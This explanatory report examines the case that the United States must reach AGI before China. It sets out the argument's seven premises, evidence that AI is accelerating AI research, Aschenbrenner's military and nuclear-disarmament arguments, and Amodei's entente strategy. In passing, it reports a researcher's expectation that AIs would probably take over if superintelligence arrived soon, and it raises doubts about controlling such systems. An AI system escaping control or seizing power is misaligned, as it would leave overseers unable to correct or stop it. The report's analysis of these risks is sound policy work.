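# The case that the United States must reach AGI first

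## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Proponents argue that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, because the first state to have it could dominate all the others. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The argument has won a wide following in American politics and industry since 2024.

Security hawks, the people who make this argument on national-security grounds, come from the AI industry, government and defence contracting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known statement of the case, the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The same year, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI and set terms for everyone else. The US-China Economic and Security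 Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have spoken of a race with China, as have defence contractors, including Chris Brose, the president of the weapons maker Anduril. Thiessen (2026) relays Brose's views with approval in *The AI danger that matters most?*.

Some hawks have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company and Pentagon supplier Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". It also reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after his essay, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. These financial interests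 are a reason to read the hawks carefully, but they don't prove them wrong. The hawks' views can also change. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner writes mostly about superintelligence, while other hawks say AGI and mean something close to it. An intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow once AI does most of the work of improving AI, would lead from AGI to superintelligence. Researchers call the loop in which each model helps to build a better successor recursive self-improvement. Without an explosion, a country that reached AGI first would have something closer to a large, cheap workforce than to a weapon.

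Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Export controls are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A lead is how far ahead one country's best AI is of another's, measured in time. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the American lead at about six and a half months, meaning that China's best models scored roughly as well on dozens of tests as American models had that much earlier.

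### The seven premises

Hawks seldom set out the whole argument, and they stress different parts of it. Assembled from their writings, it has seven premises.

1. AGI may come soon, and it would speed up its own improvement.
2. The first state to have it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning military and economic superiority so large that rivals could neither resist it nor catch up.
3. China can compete for AGI and will. Aschenbrenner wrote when Chinese models were at best level with the second tier of American laboratories, but he expected Beijing to make an all-out effort once it grasped what was at stake.
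4. Authoritarian control of AGI would be far worse than democratic control, and perhaps permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts, and perfectly obedient machines could remove both dangers.
5. No reliable agreement to slow down is available before one side is clearly ahead.
6. The United States can protect its lead from theft, both of model weights and of the unpublished methods that go into training.
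7. The winner can control the AI it builds.

A hawk who says the United States "must" reach AGI first needs all seven premises, for different reasons. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that finishing second would be a catastrophe. Premise 1 explains the urgency and provides much of the support for premise 2, since a lead of a few months can turn into dominance only if AI improves enormously in that time. Premise 5 rules out the option in which neither country hurries. Premises 6 and 7 concern the value of finishing first. If China can copy the weights, it gains every American advance too, and if nobody can control the AI, the country that builds it first is only the first to face the disaster.

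If premise 2 is false and AGI is one important technology among several, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that staying ahead is useful. Aschenbrenner writes that American leadership in hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft is "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country that falls behind in one of them can make up for it elsewhere. He claims that leadership in superintelligence is necessary because he considers it different in kind. The weaker conclusion would justify research funding, power stations and perhaps export controls, but not a serious risk of disaster to reach AGI a few months earlier.

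Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, defends something close to this weaker position. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression. But he thinks the argument is missing the step from a marginal advantage on a frontier model to military domination. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. He also asks why the calculation should leave out manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

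"Staying ahead is useful" can also still be true if premise 3, 4 or 5 is false. If China is not racing, the United States will probably be first anyway and can take its time. If Chinese control would be bad for America but not a permanent tyranny over everyone, the United States still has an ordinary national interest in leading. If an agreement is possible, a lead would help the United States negotiate it. But the claim may be false if premise 6 or 7 is, because a lead may be useless in a technology that rivals can steal or that its owner cannot steer.

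Some of the seven premises depend on each other. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because of premise 2. If being months behind could mean being behind for good, he argues, each side will be too tempted to cheat, and too afraid that the other will, for a treaty to hold. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could not have gained much by cheating. A reader who doubts that a lead of months would be decisive therefore has less reason to dismiss agreements. Aschenbrenner also says China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms, so better security at American laboratories would strengthen premise 6 but weaken premise 3.

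Hawks can answer that their argument is about risk and does not require certainty. Aschenbrenner grants that the Chinese government may prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but he would not count on it. This is a fair reply for premises 2, 3 and 4, since even a modest chance of permanent dictatorship justifies substantial precautions. It does not help with premises 6 and 7, because they are assurances, and doubt about them makes racing less attractive.

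### Three meanings of "race"

"Race" has at least three meanings in this debate, so two people can agree that the United States is in a race with China and still want opposite policies.

For some, reaching AGI first means reaching it as fast as possible. According to Thiessen, Brose argues that the United States could always have closed a Soviet lead in missiles by building more missiles, but a country with better AI uses it to build better AI still, and the country behind may never catch up, so "we cannot slow down". David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and similarly concluded that every month counts.

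Others mean keeping a lead large enough to allow caution. Aschenbrenner belongs here at least as much as among the sprinters. He thinks the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could decide whether anyone handles superintelligence safely, since a country two months ahead has no margin. A country two years ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of its compute from new capabilities to safety research. Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, likewise wants the United States to build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. In this sense of the term, the size of the lead matters more than speed, and Washington can widen the lead by slowing China as well as by speeding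 up its own work. The plan works only if the leader at some point gives up some of its lead for safety, and by Brose's logic it has a reason never to do so.

The last meaning is commercial leadership in adoption and exports. Sacks has also said that winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. The Trump administration seeks dominance largely in this way in its 2025 AI Action Plan. This goal requires neither premise 1 nor premise 2, and some of its supporters reject premise 1. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively proved wrong.

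These meanings lead to conflicting policies on chips. An official who wants room for caution will try to keep advanced chips out of China, while one who wants American technology used everywhere will be inclined to sell them there. Sacks, for example, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own.

### The argument before 2024

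American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in the field by 2030. Companies began using this fear almost immediately. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the case officially in 2021. It warned that the country was not sufficiently prepared and called for a fivefold increase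 in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on sales to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and items for supercomputers. By 2018, AI safety researchers had suggested that governments might use control of compute to restrain misuse of AI by anyone. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, describes how this general concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Transformer attributes the decision partly to worry about AGI. That worry spread through the administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, as did three ideas from the same research circles, which were that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed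 such an advantage years earlier, though not, according to The Cairo Review, as a matter of rivalry between great powers. When Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays in 2024, the US government had already adopted the policy and much of the argument's vocabulary.

### How fast AI is improving

The most direct evidence on premise 1 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI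 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR's overall best guess is that progress has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup.

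Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After allowing for this, he finds that the published scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they leave open how much AI contributed. Training compute is only one of those inputs, so both findings could be true.

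OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) finish real research work unaided. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concludes that humans remain central.

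Ramez Naam, the main sceptic here, instead estimates how long a task can be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. He puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The 16-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of several hours, because the two describe different levels of reliability. But a laboratory that wants to hand over its research needs the higher level, at least where checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it.

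Most forecasts of an early AGI rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR's original chart, published in 2025, showed it doubling about every seven months; more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the measure from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's time horizon therefore rises from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, and some past doublings required less improvement than they appeared to on the chart.

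METR extended its tests in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains that have become harder to measure. The models did poorly on tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they produced no usefulevaluations in the view of METR's staff when asked to design new ones, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgment matters for premise 1 because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, and developers cannot easily train a model on choices that take months to prove right or wrong.

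The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is much better than the evidence for any particular date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, said METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Naam thinks the gap between such forecasts and real work is widening every month. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, and 80,000 Hours reports that he expects the AIs would probably take over if that happened. He gives premise 1 a good chance of being true soon and premise 7 a poor chance.

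## Aschenbrenner's argument from decisive military advantage

Aschenbrenner makes his military case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. He mainly defends premise 2, that the first state to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage, and premise 4, that authoritarian control of it would be far worse than democratic control and perhaps permanent. He also argues that a large American lead is the best hope of avoiding an accident.

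### Decades of military research in a few years

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, the leading country could run billions of automated researchers, each smarter than the best human, and set them to work on weapons. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth aircraft and precision bombs a couple of years after that.

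Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had ample time to dig in. An attacker normally wants three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. It still won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights, aircraft and reconnaissance. He infers that a decisive advantage does not require godlike weapons, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could provide as great a military advantage.

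Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics, after which robot factories would multiply and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. The leading country could then build missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion, giving it more weapons as well as better ones.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find missile-carrying trucks and even the quietest submarines. Swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched.

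All this assumes a lead of years. He adds a more speculative version in which a lead of months is enough, because a fast intelligence explosion could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The leader might then win before it had built much hardware, for example by hacking the other side's forces and shutting them down. This version makes any American delay look dangerous, but the Gulf War does little to support it, because the coalition won with equipment that its forces had already bought and learned to use.

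### A dictatorship nobody could overthrow

Aschenbrenner says obedient machines could make a dictatorship permanent. He describes millions of robots policing the population, AI systems using near-perfect lie detection to assess every citizen for dissent, and an army that obeys one man. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, also describes an "unshakable totalitarian regime" as one possible result of a monopoly on advanced AI.

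Aschenbrenner says his worry about dictators goes beyond the view that "our values are better". He prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can experiment and correct its errors. A party with superintelligence could permanently enforce its own idea of truth, mistakes included. He admits that he does not know the Chinese government's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. But he doesn't want to depend on the goodwill of a government that censors its citizens' messages, has put a million Uyghurs in camps and has crushed Hong Kong's freedoms.

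### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a long enough lead to use part of it for safety. With a two-year lead, it could delay six months for safety and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would leave it four months behind, so in practice it would not pause.

Current estimates of the American lead are well under two years. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic gave one estimate in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, along with a guess at what the lead would be if Chinese companies could not distil American models by training their own on the outputs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, gave another to the Senate in May 2026, according to *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication.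 The lowest estimate comes from an opinion essay in the same publication.

| Estimate | Lead | Position after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "healthy" lead | 24 months | 18 months ahead |
| Chhabra, without distillation | about 18 months | about 12 months ahead |
| Michael | 6 to 12 months | level to 6 months ahead |
| Chhabra, at present | 6 to 9 months | level to 3 months ahead |
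| Opinion essay in The Cipher Brief | 2 to 3 months | 3 to 4 months behind |

On most of these figures, a six-month delay would use up most or all of the current US lead. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works only if the United States first extends its lead, by moving faster, slowing China or stopping the leaks. It would also have to know how large its lead is. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so the true lead could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

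In the last step of the plan, once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would have it offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety norms and rules against the spread of dangerous AI. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted the regime, and backed the arrangement with its military power.

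The timing of the deal would be difficult. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that the countries behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. He wants the deal partly to prevent such an attack, but he would offer it at about the moment when China has most reason to launch one. China would also have to trust the United States to keep its promise when China could soon no longer deter it. Once sabotage was no longer possible, the United States would lose its selfish reason to be generous, and only its own restraint would hold it to the deal.

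### Turning better AI into military power

Armed forces are slow to absorb new technology. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" because turning AI into a battlefield advantage takes years. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, says there that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and "trusted operational use" because they lack clean data, secure systems and clear lines of authority. Most military AI also needs an internet connection, which an enemy would cut early in a war. The essay adds that the American military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model. Paul Scharre, who studies military uses of AI, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that the two countries are in an "adoption competition" and that AI accounts for only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget.

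That share may soon be out of date. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon has asked for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, up from $225 million the year before. Trained units take time to build, but the request suggests that the department can change its priorities faster than its critics assume. Aschenbrenner could also answer that superintelligent AI would do much of the paperwork, engineering and testing that now cause the delays. The objection is strong against the claim that a lead of months is enough, but weaker if the lead is two or three years and research does move ten times as fast.

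Some critics doubt that AGI is a single point that one country can reach first. The opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes AI as a continuous technology with no single threshold that would bring a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. A guest on the podcast ChinaTalk warned against treating AGI as binary and against equating a technical breakthrough with government adoption.

The best reply to this is Brose's claim, which Thiessen relays, that a country may never recover a lost lead in AI. The claim does not depend on a finish line, because faster progress can turn a tolerable gap into an enormous one without either country crossing a threshold. Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months in two countries, and the second is six months behind the first. The second country stays six months behind, with AI half as capable. Now suppose that self-improvement cuts the doubling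 time to one month. The second country is still only six months behind on the same path, but the first country's AI is now 64 times as capable.

Brose's argument assumes that each country's progress depends mainly on its own AI, but a follower can also spend more, put more of its compute into research, or copy the leader. Chhabra thinks that distillation is why the American lead is six to nine months rather than about 18, which means that part of every American advance already ends up in Chinese models. There is no clear sign so far of a runaway lead. The opinion essay says that the gap has shrunk from more than a year to a few months, while Michael told the Senate that it had recently grown by a few months in a government evaluation. But the strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research is only about a year old, so a runaway lead could still develop.

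Economists and strategists who stress diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, object on different grounds. In their opinion essay *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, McDonald and Burrows argue that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model. Deployment matters to Aschenbrenner's argument because his industrial explosion needs factories, robots and electricity. McDonald and Burrows report that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. A shortage of these resources might limit what the United States could do with a lead in software. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could build the factories too, but it would have to start from the industry its owner already has.

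Cyber operations are the main exception to these delays. Nothing physical has to be built, and a company can set a new model to search for security flaws as soon as training ends, so a new capability could be in use within weeks. For that reason, Scharre expects armed forces to adopt AI fastest in this area. Chhabra says that six to nine months of superior cyber capability "really matters". Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, explains in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that whoever has the capability first can repair its own systems and plant hidden access in an opponent's. He calls the advantage "significant but perishable", because the other side will eventually find and fix the same flaws.

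A country with a temporary advantage is under pressure to use it early, but it is less certain what the advantage could achieve. The economics writer behind Noahpinion notes that cyberwarfare has not been decisive in any conflict so far, though he thinks AI could change that. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, and calls the result "subnuclear dominance" because it would leave the victim's nuclear weapons untouched. But the victim could then threaten nuclear retaliation.

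### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Premise 2 depends more on this question than on any other. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave a detailed sceptical answer in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, pointing out that nuclear weapons limit what even a vastly stronger country can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea. Yet the United States has been unable to dictate to either government on the matters it cares about most. If nuclear deterrence survives, the leader in AI could be far richer and better armed than China and still be unable to impose its will.

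Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying all the defender's weapons at once, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever is launched.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who has studied these countermeasures and expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years. A breakthrough does have a partial precedent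 in the Cold War, when the US Navy was for some time good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to risk a first strike.

AI may do better against missile trucks, because finding them mostly means recognising patterns in images that the United States already collects. China and Russia could respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the trucks faster. A defender therefore doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's.

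Attackers have the advantage over missile defences. Aschenbrenner mentions that Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 Iranian missiles. Winter-Levy considers defending a small country against regional rockets a poor guide to defending the whole United States. A system that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would not stop Russia's.

He is least sure about command networks, where AI might find flaws that nobody knows about. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real target, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch retaliation automatically.

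Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most developed opposing case. He agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the obstacle is cost more than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI did most of the design, testing and administration, the interceptor might cost $100,000, which would give the defender the advantage. By the mid-2030s, he argues, a country with a large AI lead could afford radar satellites that scan the oceans, underwater drones that follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads would cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

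His own figures show that a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. At the two space-launch companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending, so if AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs, which include materials and manual work, by around 70 to 80%. Pimpale replies that the price of many components mostly covers research and testing, and gives the example of a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 and contains parts worth a few thousand.

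A bigger problem is that his calculation keeps the other side's costs fixed. If China's AI were a year behind, its missiles would become cheaper too, about a year later. With both prices down tenfold, a $1 million interceptor would face a $100,000 missile, and defence would again cost more than attack. The cost ratio favours the leader only if the gap in AI stays wide throughout the years of building. China would also have warning, because it would see the satellites being launched.

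A paper in game theory, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contains a formula that helps to show what is at stake in the disagreement. Let *V* be the value of victory, *D* the damage from retaliation, *I* the cost of attacking, and *p* the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Attacking pays only if *V* is greater than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

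If, for illustration, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, victory must be worth more than 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, about 12 when it has a 90% chance, and about 2 when it has a 99% chance. AI could therefore weaken deterrence a great deal without making every submarine visible, if leaders believed its estimates. For AGI, the paper treats the loser as completely dominated and leaves out any second strike, so a country gains no safety by waiting. That result is not evidence for premise 2, because premise 2 is one of the model's assumptions.

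Getting a president to believe the AI is a serious obstacle. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then stake the country on it without a test. Lalwani also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, likewise recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other purposes.

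Both sides agree that speed matters most. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, which depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. Submarines adapt slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. In a scenario from a paper published by OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve boats had deployed, detection would be 50 years ahead of what designers would have expected at the end of the boats' lives. Software that finds submarines in existing data would be especially dangerous, since a rival might not learn that it needed to respond.

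*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents an unresolved debate among experts over whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within more people's reach. The evidence suggests that, at roughly the present pace of progress, a lead of six to twelve months would not let either country disarm the other. A lead of several years during an intelligence explosion might, and nobody can rule that out.

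Fear of such a strike could do harm long before anyone could carry it out. Pimpale expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that weaker states would hand launch decisions to AI as they saw their position slip. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of what Aschenbrenner says about vulnerable nuclear forces, but conclude that the danger to deterrence is a strong reason not to race. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, but he thinks a close race would be more dangerous than a clear American lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning, however AI develops.

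### Whose dictatorship, and over whom?

Premise 4 makes one claim about China and another about the world. The first is that China's rulers could use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. This is plausible and may not require superintelligence, since merely good, cheap AI could already monitor a great many people. But an American victory might not prevent it. Under the deal Aschenbrenner proposes, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share some of the benefits of its AI. The Communist Party could accept those terms and tighten its hold at home. The United States could prevent this only by keeping the relevant technology out of China or breaking its promise.

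The claim about the world, that China could extend its rule to everyone else, depends on premise 2. If China could not disarm the United States, it could not govern it either. If deterrence holds, a Chinese victory in AI might still mean lost influence, pressure on Taiwan and a stronger model for other autocrats. Those are serious losses for the United States, but not the end of democracy everywhere. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thinks that overstating the stakes is itself dangerous, and recalls that Cold War fears of countries falling like dominoes led Washington to back coups in Latin America and to fight in Vietnam.

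The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 gives some support to Aschenbrenner's preference for democracies. For a few years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to disarm or subdue the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy cites this as evidence that a technological monopoly need not lead to domination. He also says that American leaders held back partly because they thought the public would not tolerate such an attack. A dictator with an obedient army would have much less to fear from the public, so the episode weakens premise 2 a little and strengthens premise 4.

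Aschenbrenner's argument about error correction applies to Americans too. He writes that superintelligence would give anyone who holds it the power to crush dissent, and that the temptation to use it would be terrible. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition would resist that temptation. But elections and courts work partly because officials and soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and machines that never refuse would weaken that check in the United States as well as in China. His reason for preferring an American lead therefore holds only if the American system would keep correcting its errors even when its leaders could prevent it from doing so. His scenario also assumes that the machines obey, which neither government can take for granted.

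### How the 2024 forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and that deadline has not yet passed. Kannegieter objected in August 2024 that language models could not reason, citing the ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. The puzzles no longer support his objection, since the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. His complaint that models were too unreliable to do research alone has held up better, because OpenAI's agents still often fail at tasks that take several hours.

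Aschenbrenner's estimate of the investment AGI would need was also closer to the truth than it first seemed. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he put it at about a trillion dollars a year. In early 2025 the magazine noted that Stargate, the largest project then announced, came to about a tenth of that. The opinion essay in The Cipher Brief now puts the commitments of American technology companies at more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027.

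Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. Stanford researchers quoted by AEI concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead" in AI. But he expected China to catch up partly by theft, and the leak that Chhabra and Michael complain about most is distillation, which the chapter does not mention. The two-year lead that his safety plan relies on has not appeared.

Aschenbrenner's military forecasts remain untested because the events he describes would all come after superintelligence. They include a century of weapons research compressed into a shorter period, robot factories and the disarming of a nuclear power.

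## The entente strategy of Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a two-year lead that the United States does not have. Dario Amodei's plan is largely about how to get such a lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips from China. He first described the plan in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty. Anthropic, the company he runs, has since adopted much the same position.

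Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and uses "powerful AI" instead. He describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in early 2025 he told ChinaTalk to imagine ten million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. This is more capable than AGI as this report uses the term, and close to superintelligence.

### A coalition with a stick and a carrot

Amodei expects AI to improve health almost regardless of who builds it, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to do the same for democracy or peace, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. Better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats in particular. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that autocracies cannot overpower them and democracies can prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries.

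His "current guess" at how to do this is for a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick, and offer the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Even a temporary lead might be enough to start this process, and Amodei hopes it could end in an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

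In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, and that the paper sets out roughly the strategy he describes. He does not name its authors or cite any of its findings, so the essay's case rests on his own reasoning. Frelinger and Mueller published a different strategy with RAND in 2026. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark also links the term to Amodei and RAND, and he calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

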